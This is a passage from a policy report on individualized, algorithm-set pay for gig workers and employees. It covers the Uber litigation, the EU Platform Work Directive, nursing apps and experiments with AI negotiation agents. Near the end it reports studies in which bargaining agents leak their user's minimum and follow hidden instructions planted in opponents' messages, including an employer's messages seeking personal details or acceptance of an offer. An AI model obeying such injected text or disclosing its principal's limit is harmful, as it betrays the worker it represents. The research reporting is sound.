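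The organization defines the loss as the difference between what drivers received and what they would have received without dynamic pay. Like the Oxford audit, this calculation has to separate the effect of the formula from the effects of extra drivers or weaker demand. If Uber would otherwise have cut every driver's rate without using personal data, the alleged privacy breach did not cause the whole loss. Compensation for distress, or an order to change the system, would not depend on what Uber would otherwise have paid.

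A litigation funder, Innsworth Capital, is paying for the case. If the drivers win, the funder can take up to 25% of their compensation, or 22.5% from union members, unless Uber pays the fee. The case is at an early stage. Under Dutch law, the court must decide whether the organization may represent the drivers before it considers whether Uber broke the law.

The Dutch regulator fined Uber almost €825 million in August 2026, which may encourage the drivers, but the fine concerned automated account deactivations rather than pay. Uber calls the fine disproportionate and says it will appeal (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Deactivation is also an easier case under Article 22, because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn, while a driver who gets a low offer can wait for another.

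### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, requires member states to pass laws protecting people who work through digital platforms. Most of its rules on algorithms cover the self-employed as well as employees.

The official text on EUR-Lex defines automated decision-making systems to include those affecting earnings, "including the pricing of individual assignments". It also includes systems that merely support a decision, so a platform cannot escape the rules by having an employee approve whatever the software suggests. These articles matter most for pay:

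| Article | Main requirements | Consequence for pay |
|---|---|---|
| 7: limits on data | No processing of data on emotional state or private conversations, no data collection while someone is not offering or doing platform work, and no predicting whether workers will organize | Platforms can still learn from accepted and refused offers |
| 8: risk assessment | Assess the effects of data processing, seek workers' views and give the assessment to their representatives | Representatives can question a pay system's use of data |
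| 9: transparency | Disclose the main parameters of automated decisions, their relative importance, and how a worker's data or behaviour influences the result | A platform must disclose acceptance history if it is a main parameter |
| 10: human oversight | Evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, and have a human decide on suspensions and dismissals | Software can still set pay |
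| 11: human review | Explain automated decisions on request, and answer requests for a review within two weeks | A driver can contest a low offer, but the trip will have gone |
| 13: consultation | Inform and consult employees' representatives before introducing or substantially changing these systems | Representatives get a say, but no veto over the pay formula |

Article 7 does not prohibit the central method of individualized pay. A platform may still observe that a driver almost never turns down a trip, although it may not infer that she is depressed. The list of banned inferences also omits how badly someone needs money. Colorado's vetoed bill was stricter on this point because it covered data on workers' financial circumstances.

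Article 9 of the directive gives drivers stronger rights to information than they have now. Uber's denials that it uses acceptance history have so far come mainly in statements to journalists. The directive requires it to disclose formally how drivers' behaviour affects automated decisions, and a regulator could penalize it for a false disclosure. Workers' representatives receive a fuller account than individual drivers do, and authorities can request one too. The article also lets people transfer the data their work generates, including ratings, and have a platform send it directly to a third party. A union collecting drivers' records could use this right instead of piecing together dozens of files.

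Platforms must also give workers a private way to contact one another, which could help drivers compare offers and organize refusals (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo, a food-delivery company, had unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts when they missed work, even if they were sick or on strike. The software applied the same rule to everyone, but that rule penalized striking.

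### Who met the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only four met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). They were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it. France was still drafting its law, while Germany and Denmark had not published one.

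Governments that miss the directive's deadline risk fines from the EU's Court of Justice, but its duties generally do not bind private companies until a country writes them into its own law. German drivers can already use the GDPR against Uber, but they will probably have to wait for a German law before they can demand the disclosures in Article 9 of the directive.

Lithuania has at least debated going further on pay. Savickas (2026), in *Should algorithms dictate the price for gig workers?*, reported in June that its government was split over whether a human or software should set the price of a ride or delivery. Parliament has since adopted changes to the Labour Code on algorithmic management, according to 15min's *Nuo sausio*, but it is unclear whether they settle that question. If a person had to price each trip, platforms would probably need to return to something like a rate card, but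 little would change if a person only had to approve the formula.

Estonia's law makes platforms explain how automated decisions affect workers and gives workers more ways to contest them, according to Деловые ведомости's *Работа через приложения по-новому* (2026). The ride-hail company Bolt and the delivery company Wolt expected the bill to bring no serious changes to how they operate, Деловые ведомости reported in August. Slovakia's law is also meant to give platform workers more protection, according to Teraz.sk's *Podmienky práce pre digitálne platformy sa sprísnia* (2026). There is no clear evidence that any of the four countries has banned individualized pay.

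### What an explanation would tell a driver

Suppose a platform discloses that its offers depend on distance, time, demand and the driver's past responses, in that order. Two drivers receive this explanation. One is offered £12 for a trip and the other £13. The explanation is accurate, but neither driver learns that the other's offer was different.

A ranking of factors can also make a personal adjustment look trivial. Suppose payments typically vary by £10 around their average, mostly because trips differ in length, and the platform also raises or lowers each driver's offers by £1 according to the driver's history. Statisticians usually measure a factor's importance by its share of the squared variation, by which the personal adjustment accounts for about 1% (1² compared with 10²). The company could plausibly leave it off a list of "main parameters", even though a driver who loses £1 on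 each of 130 trips a month loses £1,560 a year.

A driver could more usefully ask what the same trip would have paid if they had refused half of their recent offers. The Court of Justice's credit-scoring judgment supports this approach, because the court suggested that a company could explain a decision by showing how much different personal data would have changed the result. A platform that answered "the same £12" would be making a specific claim about individualized pay, though the driver would still have no way to check it.

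Drivers' own files may not help them much, because even a complete file shows a driver only his or her own offers. Brahim Ben Ali, who drove for Uber near Lille until 2019, saw colleagues earning more than he did and asked Uber for all his data. He says Uber refused or only partly met each request, according to Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’*. His union then worked with PersonalData.IO, a Geneva association that tries to reconstruct how Uber's system works from drivers' data.

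Pooling files could solve that problem if enough drivers in one city took part. Suppose a city has 5,000 drivers who each receive 176 offers a month, and the platform offers every trip to two of them, for a total of 440,000 trips a month. If 100 randomly chosen drivers pooled their files, the pool would contain both offers for about 176 of those trips. With 500 drivers, the number would rise to about 4,400, because a pool five times as large produces about 25 times as many matches.

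The files would have to include refused offers, each with the time, the distance to the pickup and a trip number. The Oxford team's files lacked these. Even perfect records might show only that the platform raised its offer to the second driver because the first had refused the trip.

An inspector with access to the software could test for individualized pay directly by pricing the same trip at the same moment for two drivers with different histories. The inspector would need to test bonuses and dispatch separately.

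Data protection authorities can already demand the information they need for an investigation, but they are sometimes slow. French drivers complained about Uber in 2020, and the fine for automated deactivations came six years later. Proving that pay is individualized would also not be enough to stop it, because the directive requires platforms to disclose how workers' behaviour affects their pay but not to make equal offers for the same job.

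## Pay-setting software for ordinary employees

Every trip Uber offers a driver can help it learn the lowest pay that driver will accept. Employers have far fewer chances to learn this about their employees, most of whom agree to a wage and keep it for months. But software now handles many of the hours, shifts and bonuses that, along with the wage, determine an employee's paycheck, and personal data could affect any of them. Vendors sell software that could individualize employees' pay, but there is little evidence that employers use it that way.

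### What the vendors sell

The widest search so far is Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages*, a 2025 study by Dubal and the political scientist Wilneida Negrón. They started with 500 companies that market machine-learning products for managing workers and rated the risk that each company's products would lead to "surveillance pay", their term for pay that software sets using detailed data, including data from monitoring workers. They judged 20 companies high-risk. Nine of these sell to many industries, five specialize in customer service, four in health care, and one each in delivery and manufacturing.

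Dubal and Negrón looked at what data the products collect, whether they connect to payroll, and whether workers can see or challenge the results. They also distinguished products that shape the pay structure, for example by helping to set the pay tiers for a whole call centre, from those that calculate individual pay, for example by cutting one agent's bonus because her calls scored badly.

Sixteen of the 20 vendors link their products to payroll or personnel systems. Such a link would make it easy to use a score to change someone's pay, but scheduling software also needs one just to report hours worked.

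The study is less convincing about how the products affect pay. Dubal and Negrón write that software from Level AI and Uniphore, which analyses customer calls, "very likely" leads to automated wage calculations. But they also list both companies among those whose products do not connect to pay systems based on performance scores. A manager could still read the scores and adjust a bonus by hand, but then the software would not be calculating the wage.

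Dubal and Negrón name Intuit, Salesforce and Colgate-Palmolive among the employers using these tools. But an employer might buy call-analysis software to train its staff and never use it to set their pay. Only the employer's settings and payroll records could show whether the software affects pay. The 20 vendors are 4% of the 500, but the share of workers affected could be higher or lower, because one vendor may have thousands of customers and another only a few.

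Surveillance pay is also a broad category. Like a sales commission, a bonus for good call scores depends on what the employer knows about each worker but doesn't require guessing how little the worker would accept. The study's most direct claim about personal targeting outside gig work comes from a Japanese union, which alleges that an employer's wage-setting software lowered the pay of union organizers. If that is true, their pay was individualized to punish them rather than to find the least they would accept.

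### From the time clock to the paycheck

Negrón describes four stages by which data about a worker reaches a paycheck in *Move Algorithmic-Driven Pay and Scheduling Systems From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages*, a June 2026 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists. Systems capture the data, combine it with pay rules, decide what the rules require, and pay out the result.

Suppose Ruth, a hospital aide, earns $20 an hour. This week she has four shifts, each with eight paid hours and an unpaid half-hour meal break. She works through two of the breaks and clocks in four minutes late once.

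| Stage | What happens to Ruth's data | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The time clock records her arrivals and departures but not her missed breaks | None yet |
| Integrate | Payroll combines her times with the rules on breaks and bonuses, and the scheduling system receives her late arrival | None yet |
| Decide | One rule deducts half an hour per shift for meals | She loses $20 for the hour she worked |
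| Decide | Another rule cancels the weekly bonus of anyone more than three minutes late | She loses $50 |
| Decide | A third rule offers Saturday's shift, which pays $3 an hour extra, to punctual staff first | She misses a $184 shift |
| Pay out | Payroll pays her for 32 hours | She gets $640 instead of $710 |

Ruth's posted wage stays the same, but her pay for the week falls by 10%, even without counting the Saturday shift. The meal rule applies to everyone and leaves her unpaid for work she did. The other two rules use her record, but they would apply in the same way to any colleague who was late.

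If the software predicted that Ruth would not quit over $50 and gave her a stricter lateness threshold than a colleague who might, it would be exploiting how much she will tolerate. Her payslip would not show whether this had happened. Negrón therefore wants states to require employers to log every change that affects pay, along with the rule and data that caused it. If the log were missing, investigators would presume that the worker's account was correct, provided it was reasonable. The log could also show whether an outside company had supplied a "reliability" score.

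The memo's examples from ordinary workplaces involve payroll mistakes and harsh software settings. Workers at Yale New Haven Health alleged that the employer rounded their hours and deducted meal breaks they had not fully taken. Oregon state workers reached a $15 million settlement over wage errors after the state introduced new payroll software. In 2021, after a ransomware attack on the timekeeping company Kronos, employers spent weeks reconstructing people's hours, and the food company Cargill later settled related wage claims for $2.4 million. These cases show that payroll software can cut many people's pay without changing their wage rates, but not that any employer tailored pay to what a worker would accept. Negrón allows that surveillance wages may not yet be widespread beyond gig work, and argues that states should act before they are.

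Delivery work offers a clearer case of personal data changing pay. Dubal and Negrón cite a 2022 White House document about a company that put AI cameras in its delivery vans to score drivers' safety. The system penalized drivers when other cars cut them off, so some wrongly lost a bonus. The bonus did depend on each driver's record, but the problem was that the system measured driving badly. Dubal and Negrón also cite a 2020 analysis that found a new algorithm at Shipt, a grocery-delivery company, had reduced the pay of 40% of workers. A new formula that treated every worker alike could have the same effect if some workers usually took the kinds of orders that now paid less.

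### Bidding for nursing shifts

App-based nursing comes closer to individualized pay, partly because workers on some apps propose their own rates. The Roosevelt Institute (2024) published interviews with 29 American nurses and nursing assistants who used four apps: CareRev, Clipboard Health, ShiftKey and ShiftMed. On ShiftKey, workers bid for a shift by entering the lowest hourly rate they will accept. Fortune (2026) reports that the lowest bid wins on Clipboard Health.

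A nurse in such an auction has a reason to bid above her limit, but less of one as more people compete. Suppose nurses' limits are spread evenly between $18 and $30 an hour, and nobody knows anyone else's. If all *n* bidders choose their bids in the way that pays them best, a nurse whose limit is *c* will bid:

***c* + (30 − *c*) / *n***

With a limit of $20, she bids $25 against one rival, $22 against four and $21 against nine. Competition therefore pushes her pay towards her limit without any algorithm guessing it. The platform also learns more from her bids than Uber learns from a driver's yes or no. If she bids $22 against four rivals, it can calculate that her limit is $20. Real nurses will not bid so precisely, but a long record of bids would still reveal a lot.

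The interviews don't show whether any platform uses its records this way. Aisha, a nursing assistant in Georgia, told researchers that ShiftKey sometimes recommended a bid of $23.25 and sometimes $25.58, according to the AI Now Institute's *Primer on Gig Nursing* (2026). The difference could reflect the shift or the facility, unless equally qualified workers saw different recommendations for the same shift.

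The Roosevelt Institute also reports that two nurses can get different pay from the same app for the same hours at the same hospital. Bidding alone would produce that result. The report infers that apps "may" also set pay using a nurse's past bids or debts, but it cites no evidence that any app does. AI Now Institute's *Uber for Nursing* (2026) repeats an advocate's warning that companies can use signs of financial trouble, such as a payday loan, to infer how little someone will accept. The warning does not identify a nursing app that has done this.

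Workers would struggle to find out how ShiftKey's system works, because their contract bans them from using outside apps or data-scraping tools to study it. That ban could rule out a project like FairFare, a tool that pooled Colorado drivers' records.

Fees are better documented. Aisha pays ShiftKey $7.97 a shift for background checks and insurance, which lowers her pay by about $1 an hour on an eight-hour shift without changing the rate she bid. Another ShiftKey worker, Ashley, averages $23 an hour but takes home roughly $13 after costs. Fees account for only about $1 of that gap, so most of it must come from unpaid time and other expenses.

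Bidding has not made these jobs pay less per hour than ordinary employment, at least before expenses. The nursing assistants interviewed reported an average of $22 an hour, compared with $18.33 for employed assistants nationally, and the nurses reported $59, compared with $45.42. The comparison is rough because it uses self-reported pay from a few workers and national averages for employees. Most of the apps also provide no benefits and leave workers to pay their own payroll taxes, although ShiftMed treats its workers as employees.

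### When rival employers use the same software

Hospitals can also buy software that recommends what to pay. CareRev's Smart Rates tool recommends hourly pay for each shift based on "market demand and past performance", according to the AI Now Institute. A manager at Mercy, a hospital chain, said that such technology lets it offer the most money where and when the need is greatest. This is dynamic pay. Another administrator said that without pricing software the hospital would probably "blanket a pay increase for whoever picked up a shift". The platform in the five-driver example had the same problem when it offered every driver a single rate.

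A separate danger is that pay could fall further if competing hospitals all follow one vendor's advice. Suppose an hour of a nurse's work is worth $60 to any hospital in a city. Under the markdown formula given earlier, a hospital that sets pay alone and faces a labour supply elasticity of 4 pays 4/5 of $60, or $48. If every hospital lowers pay together, nurses cannot find better pay at another hospital in the city and can respond only by working less, leaving the city or leaving nursing. The elasticity facing the hospitals as a group is therefore lower, perhaps 1.5. A vendor that maximized its clients' combined profit would then recommend 1.5/2.5 of $60, or $36.

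This can happen without any hospital speaking to another, but only if the vendor aims for the clients' combined profit and enough local hospitals follow its advice. If the vendor worked out the best rate for each hospital separately, taking rivals' pay as given, it would still recommend $48. Each hospital would also be tempted to offer a little more than $36 to fill its shifts. The AI Now Institute says these systems raise "troubling questions about algorithmic collusion" but does not show that any hospitals have suppressed wages this way. The danger also depends on CareRev's share of each local market, and its 650 facilities are spread across the country.

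The best evidence on pooled pay data is more reassuring. It comes from *What's My Employee Worth?* (Cullen, Li and Perez-Truglia, 2022), which examines a tool that the largest American payroll company built from its clients' records. The tool lets employers look up the typical salary for a job. American law bars employers from sharing pay information with one another but lets them buy aggregated figures from a third party. In a survey of personnel managers, 87.6% said they use such benchmarks.

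The researchers compared 586 firms that gained access to the tool with 1,419 similar firms that did not, and jobs that firms looked up with jobs they didn't. For the jobs they looked up, firms' starting salaries differed from the benchmark by an average of 19.8% before they got access and 14.9% afterwards. Firms that had been paying less than the benchmark raised their starting salaries towards it, and firms that had been paying more lowered theirs.

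Average pay did not fall. In low-skill jobs such as bank teller and receptionist, it rose by 5.0% or 6.7%, depending on the comparison group, and new hires in these jobs also seemed more likely to stay for a year. Some workers were still paid less, because firms that would otherwise have made unusually generous offers could see that they didn't need to.

These results do not rule out the hospital example. Cullen and colleagues measured what happened when some firms gained access, not when every employer in a market did. Their theoretical model predicts that universal access would raise pay, but it assumes that firms keep competing for workers. The tool also showed a typical salary and left the decision to the employer, whereas Smart Rates recommends what to pay. Benchmarking narrows differences in pay for the same job, which is the opposite of what individualized pay does. Workers could face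 both problems at once if a vendor used pooled data to set a low typical rate and personal data to vary it from worker to worker.

### California's 2026 laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed four workplace AI laws on 30 September 2026. The main one, SB 947, takes effect on 1 July 2027. He had vetoed an earlier version in 2025. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies mainly on one, a person must corroborate the result with other information or the underlying data. The employer must also notify the employee in writing and, on request, describe the personal data the system used. The penalty is $500 per violation.

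Late amendments narrowed the law. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed the rules on deactivating accounts, so the law probably does not cover drivers who work as contractors. Legislators also dropped workers' rights to get a copy of their last 12 months of data and to sue for damages themselves.

The other three laws cover different subjects, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). SB 951 requires employers to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff. AB 1883 restricts surveillance that infers emotions or collects data from the nervous system, and AB 1331 generally bans surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms.

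Unlike Colorado's vetoed bill, none of the four directly regulates how software sets pay. AB 1883 could limit one input to pay decisions, for instance if a call centre wanted to base bonuses on software's reading of an agent's mood. SB 947 bans using automated systems to break labour law, but failing to pay Ruth for the hour she worked through her breaks would already be illegal. It also bans using these systems to predict who will exercise their legal rights and then act against those people, which could cover pay cuts for union organizers of the kind alleged in Japan. The state privacy agency's separate rules on automated decisions remain in force and might apply to pay.

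If Ruth's hospital wanted to fire her because software had flagged her lateness, SB 947 would require a person to check the decision first. The hospital could still let the software cancel her $50 bonus, unless a court decided that the cancellation counted as discipline.

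## Experiments in which AI agents bargain

A driver offered $10 for a trip cannot ask for $13. Haggling over every trip would take people too long, but language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could do it in seconds. A platform could then bargain with each driver separately, and drivers could use their own models to bargain for them.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, report that Walmart already uses AI agents, models that act on somebody's behalf, to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. There is little field evidence on hiring talks or pay offers, so most of what follows comes from experiments in which agents bargain over goods or invented jobs.

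### How much a stronger model gains

The most realistic experiment used people's own belongings. In December 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude interview 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how an agent for each employee then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employee. Each agent worked only from its own employee's interview. Anthropic ran the market four times, twice with only Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time. In the other two runs, each employee had a 50% chance of being represented by the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead.

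For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were about 13% and 12% of the average price, which was about $20. Opus agents may have gained some of this advantage by finding better trading partners rather than by bargaining better.

The employees rated deals made by the two models as equally fair, and of the 28 who had each model once in the mixed runs, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. A survey this small could miss a modest preference for Opus, but it suggests that a worker with a poor agent might not realize it.

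Workers sell their labour, so the results for sellers matter most here. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over cars, electronics and homes. Both sides saw the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew the budget. As a baseline, the researchers used DeepSeek-R1, then one of the strongest models, on both sides. Weaker models paid 1% to 2% more when they replaced it as the buyer and got 7% to 14% less when they replaced it as the seller.

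Those percentages are shares of the whole price, and the percentage loss in worker surplus could be much larger. If a job pays $20 and the worker would accept $16, a 14% cut takes $2.80 of her $4 surplus, or 70%.

The models in that experiment are now old, and newer results are more mixed. Liang and Xu had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargain 9,840 times over supply contracts. The buyer knew what demand would be like, while the seller knew only the odds. When both models came from the same company, the stronger one did better, and giving it to the other side shifted about 17 percentage points of the gains from the deal. When the models came from different companies, strength did not reliably predict which did better. Alibaba's best model, for example, kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' best models. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost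 money for one side in 19% of negotiations, while the strongest models never accepted such contracts.

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) gave 13 models the same simulated opponent, so no model could do well by facing a weaker one. Each model was given its own limit but had to estimate the opponent's. GPT-4o-mini won 19% of the available gains, GPT-5.5 won 61% and Claude Opus 4.6 won 69%. A fixed rule that moved each offer 30% of the remaining distance to its limit won 39%, about twice GPT-4o-mini's share.

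### Do instructions make up for a weak model?

A worker who cannot afford the best model can still give a cheaper one good instructions. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a competition that tested instructions from 253 people in about 120,000 negotiations, including some between a recruiter and a job candidate. Agents told to be warm closed more deals but got less from each one, while dominant agents got more. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the competition shows how instructions change a weak bargainer's results, but not whether they can help it match a strong one.

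In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices after Anthropic adjusted for the higher prices that aggressive sellers had requested in their interviews. *Project Swap* (2026), Anthropic's sequel in which employees' agents traded books, found that the model mattered more than the instructions. But *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) cites an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which results varied more when people's agents bargained than when people bargained themselves, which suggests that differences between people carry over into the instructions they write.

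In Liang and Xu's experiment, telling both agents how much each side would lose by waiting had a large effect on how they split the gains. These numbers accounted for 90% of the variation that the experimental design could explain. A driver with rent due tomorrow could therefore have her agent bargain as if she could wait a week. But both agents in the experiment received these numbers as facts, whereas a platform that has watched a driver accept every trip for a month may not believe that she is patient.

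An agent also needs information about what its user wants. In *Project Swap*, after a five-minute chat with someone, an agent correctly predicted which of two books the person would prefer 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents had too little information about their users. A driver's new agent would have the same problem, while the platform might have years of records on her.

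### When the buyer knows the seller's limit

A platform's agent that knew the lowest pay a driver would accept should be able to push her pay down towards it. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested this kind of advantage with cheap goods such as rice and soap. Two copies of the same model bargained for up to six rounds. In each round both named a price, and if the buyer offered at least what the seller asked, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices. The table shows the seller's share of the available gains. In a pay negotiation, the employer would be the buyer and the worker would be the seller.

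| Model | Neither knows the other's limit | Both know both limits | Only the buyer knows both | Only the seller knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47% | 48% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 44% | 64% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51% | 46% | 62% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56% | 50% | 67% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60% | 43% | 64% | 42% |

With all five models, the better-informed side got less than half of the gains, although bargaining theory predicts that it would get most of them. The side that didn't know the other's limit usually opened with a demand beyond it, while the informed side made a more modest opening demand and conceded more.

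Employers could probably fix this. After being trained to maximize its own profit, a small model, Qwen3-8B, got better deals and became less honest. A platform that knows the lowest pay a driver will accept can also skip the bargaining and make one final offer just above it.

### Salary advice for women and men

Many people ask a chatbot what salary to request, then negotiate themselves. Born, Curhan and Bowles tested whether this advice depends on the candidate's gender in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026). They asked each of four models for a target salary 20,000 times, keeping the qualifications, experience and job the same and changing only the candidate's first name and pronouns.

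All four models recommended more for men. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. The average gap was $5,820, but Claude accounts for most of it. The other two models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, must have averaged about $2,900. In an earlier round of 6,000 open-ended questions, in which the user stated their gender outright, the gap was $2,408.

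The models also advised women to give higher priority to asking for remote work and parental leave, and men to give higher priority to company shares and relocation help. Women may on average care more about flexible work, and some would accept lower pay to get it. But these candidates had said nothing about their preferences or families, so the models were applying a group average to individuals.

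Researchers have run such tests for several years. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024) examined ChatGPT, and *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) asked models what salary different users should open with for junior and senior jobs in Denver. The newer results show no sign that the problem is disappearing, since the largest gap came from a 2026 model and the smallest from the oldest of the four models tested. Models released since then may differ.

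Born and colleagues did not test whether people follow the advice or end up with different pay. If people do follow it, a woman could earn less even though her employer has learned nothing about her and treats every applicant alike.

### Bargaining over a whole job

Models can also compete with trained negotiators in a simulated hiring negotiation. In *PieArena* (2026), students who had taken a semester-long negotiation course bargained with GPT-5 over a job offer with several terms. The students got 53.8% of the gains and GPT-5 got 46.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant with only 40 negotiations. Most job applicants have had no such training, so an employer could use a model like this to bargain better than many of them can.

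When an offer has several terms, both sides can gain by trading one for another, such as a later start date for slightly lower pay. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) describes a model that finds out what each side cares about and looks for terms that suit both, without bargaining itself. Such a model would be less useful for a single car ride, where price is the main thing left to settle.

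### When a worker's agent can raise pay

In the earlier five-driver example, the first driver would accept $8 for a trip worth $19 to the platform. If the platform offers her $9 and never changes an offer, even a very good agent can only accept or refuse, and if it refuses she gets nothing. The agent could still stop her from accepting a trip that pays less than her fuel and time are worth.

The agent can help a driver more if the platform learns from her answers. In Kala's model, a low-limit driver who looks ahead to the next offer raises her first payment from $8 to $13.40. Software could look ahead for her on every offer, though refusing still risks losing the trip to another driver.

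Rival offers help much more. Suppose two platforms want the same driver at once, for trips worth $19 to one and $17 to the other. Her agent can get them to bid against each other until the second drops out, and she gets about $17. Nearly all of that gain comes from the second bidder. Similarly, in *Project Deal*, an Opus agent listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent listed the same ruby at $40, and a buyer negotiated the price down to $35.

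Software would also make it easier for drivers to work on several apps at once, because it could compare two offers that are on screen for only a few seconds. But platforms might forbid drivers to use such software, much as ShiftKey's contract bars nurses from studying its system with outside apps.

An agent that serves many workers can also learn when refusing an offer earns a worker more. Suppose a driver turns down $10 and waits three minutes for the next offer, which costs her $1 if her time is worth $20 an hour. She comes out $2 ahead if the next offer is $13 and $1 behind if it is $10 again, so refusing earns her more on average if it brings the $13 offer more than a third of the time.

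A single driver would struggle to learn how often that happens. At the averages in Kala's data, a driver refuses about 46 offers a month, spread across all kinds of trips and all hours. An agent serving 500 such drivers would see about 23,000 refusals a month, along with what the platform offered next. The pooled trip records from Colorado do not include this information.

The same agent could refuse offers for all its drivers at once. If the five drivers agreed to hold out for $15, the platform could not secretly get one of them to accept $14, because their shared agent would receive the offer and reject it. Competition law may forbid self-employed drivers from setting a common price this way.

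### Agents that reveal the limit

An agent bargaining for a worker needs to know the least she will accept, and it may reveal that number to the other side. Liu (*Faithful Delegates?*, 2026) tested 17 models that anyone can download, each in 1,435 simulated negotiations with recruiters, landlords, insurers and others. Depending on the model, the agent revealed its user's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations. In one, the agent told an internet company that its client would file a complaint unless she got at least $145, and the company paid exactly that amount.

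Liu had programmed the opponent to offer exactly the agent's limit as soon as it learned what that limit was. A simple rule-based agent won 70% of the gains against this opponent, but none once Liu added a sentence disclosing the limit. This is close to a worst case, since Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that models often fail to exploit a limit they know. But a platform could put the limit directly into its pay formula, which would not have that weakness.

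The best performer in Liu's test disclosed its user's limit in only 2% of negotiations, and the leading commercial models, which Liu did not test, may disclose it as rarely. Even an agent that doesn't state the limit can reveal it by conceding in a predictable pattern. The other side can also hide instructions in its messages. When Liu tried this, the agents followed the instructions in 5% to 57% of cases. An employer could use such a message to ask a worker's agent for her personal details or tell it to accept an offer.

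An employer that supplies a worker's agent could learn what she will accept without any tricks. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect firms to compete to build AI agents and make money from them, and a platform could offer its drivers one for free. A driver might tell the agent that she needs $60 by tonight and won't go below $9 a trip. Unless a law or contract kept the platform from reading this, it would immediately learn what it would otherwise have to infer from months of refusals. The platform could also give drivers a weaker model than it uses itself. A union or a driver-owned company could provide an independent agent instead, but it would have to pay for a model good enough to compete with the platform's.

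## What the cases share, where they differ, and what better AI would change

The table compares the main cases. In the last column, "shown" means somebody observed a company treating individual workers differently. "Inferred" means a researcher offered this as the explanation for a pattern in pay, and "alleged" means workers or campaigners say it happened.

| Case | What varied | What the payer knew | What workers saw | How easily they could leave | Individual treatment |
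|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone tests in California | Rate | Location, earnings, acceptances and refusals | Only their own offers, outside the test | One large rival | Different offers shown, but not the reason |
| British audit by Binns and colleagues | Rate and waiting time | The same | Their own offers, and later a weekly take rate | Rival apps | Not tested |
| American change of 2022, studied by Kala | Rate | The same | Their own offers | One large rival | Inferred from accepted trips |
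| Platform X | Assignment | Hours worked, through a 30-day score | The rule, their score and their rank | About 1% used a second app on a given day | Shown for assignments, with equal rates |
| New York's ride-hail floor | Hours, through lockouts | Location, earnings, acceptances and refusals | The minimum rates | One large rival | Not tested |
| European claim against Uber | Rate and assignment | The same | Their own offers | Rival apps | Alleged, and Uber denies it |
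| Nursing apps | Rate, through bids | Past bids | Their own bids, sometimes a suggested rate | Other apps or ordinary jobs | Inferred, but bidding could explain it |
| Payroll software | Bonuses, deductions and shifts | Time and performance records | A payslip | Only by changing jobs | Alleged by one Japanese union |

No one has observed a company in these cases lowering one worker's rate because it expected that worker to accept less. The evidence of individual treatment is clearest for Platform X, the Asian ride-hail company that gave some drivers priority for trips, because the company told drivers the rule. The evidence elsewhere may be weaker as much because companies keep their rules secret as because they treat workers equally.

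Most of these workers also had few other options for work. A company can pay such workers less without individualizing their pay, so personal data is only one of the ways AI could affect pay.

### Knowledge, substitutes and control

AI could weaken workers' bargaining power by giving payers more information about the least a worker will accept, by doing the worker's job, or by giving payers more control over how they make offers. For example, a payer could make millions of separate offers that each expire in seconds.

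Drivers do not bargain over trips today, but bargaining is a useful benchmark. Suppose the two sides split the gain from a trip equally:

**wage = (the most the platform would pay + the least the driver would accept) / 2**

If a trip is worth $19 to the platform, the driver will accept no less than $10, and they split the difference, the wage is $14.50. If a driverless car can do the trip for $13, the platform will not pay a driver more than that, and the wage falls to $11.50. If the platform knows the driver's minimum and makes one final offer, the wage is $10.

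That last figure combines the effects of knowledge and control. The next table separates them, using the same five drivers, whose limits are $8, $10, $12, $14 and $16. It shows the pay of the driver whose limit is $10.

| How the two sides reach a wage | No driverless cars | Driverless cars at $13 a trip |
|---|---|---|
| They bargain and split the gain equally | $14.50 | $11.50 |
| The platform makes one final offer but can't tell drivers apart | $12 | $10 |
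| The platform makes one final offer and knows the driver's limit | $10 | $10 |

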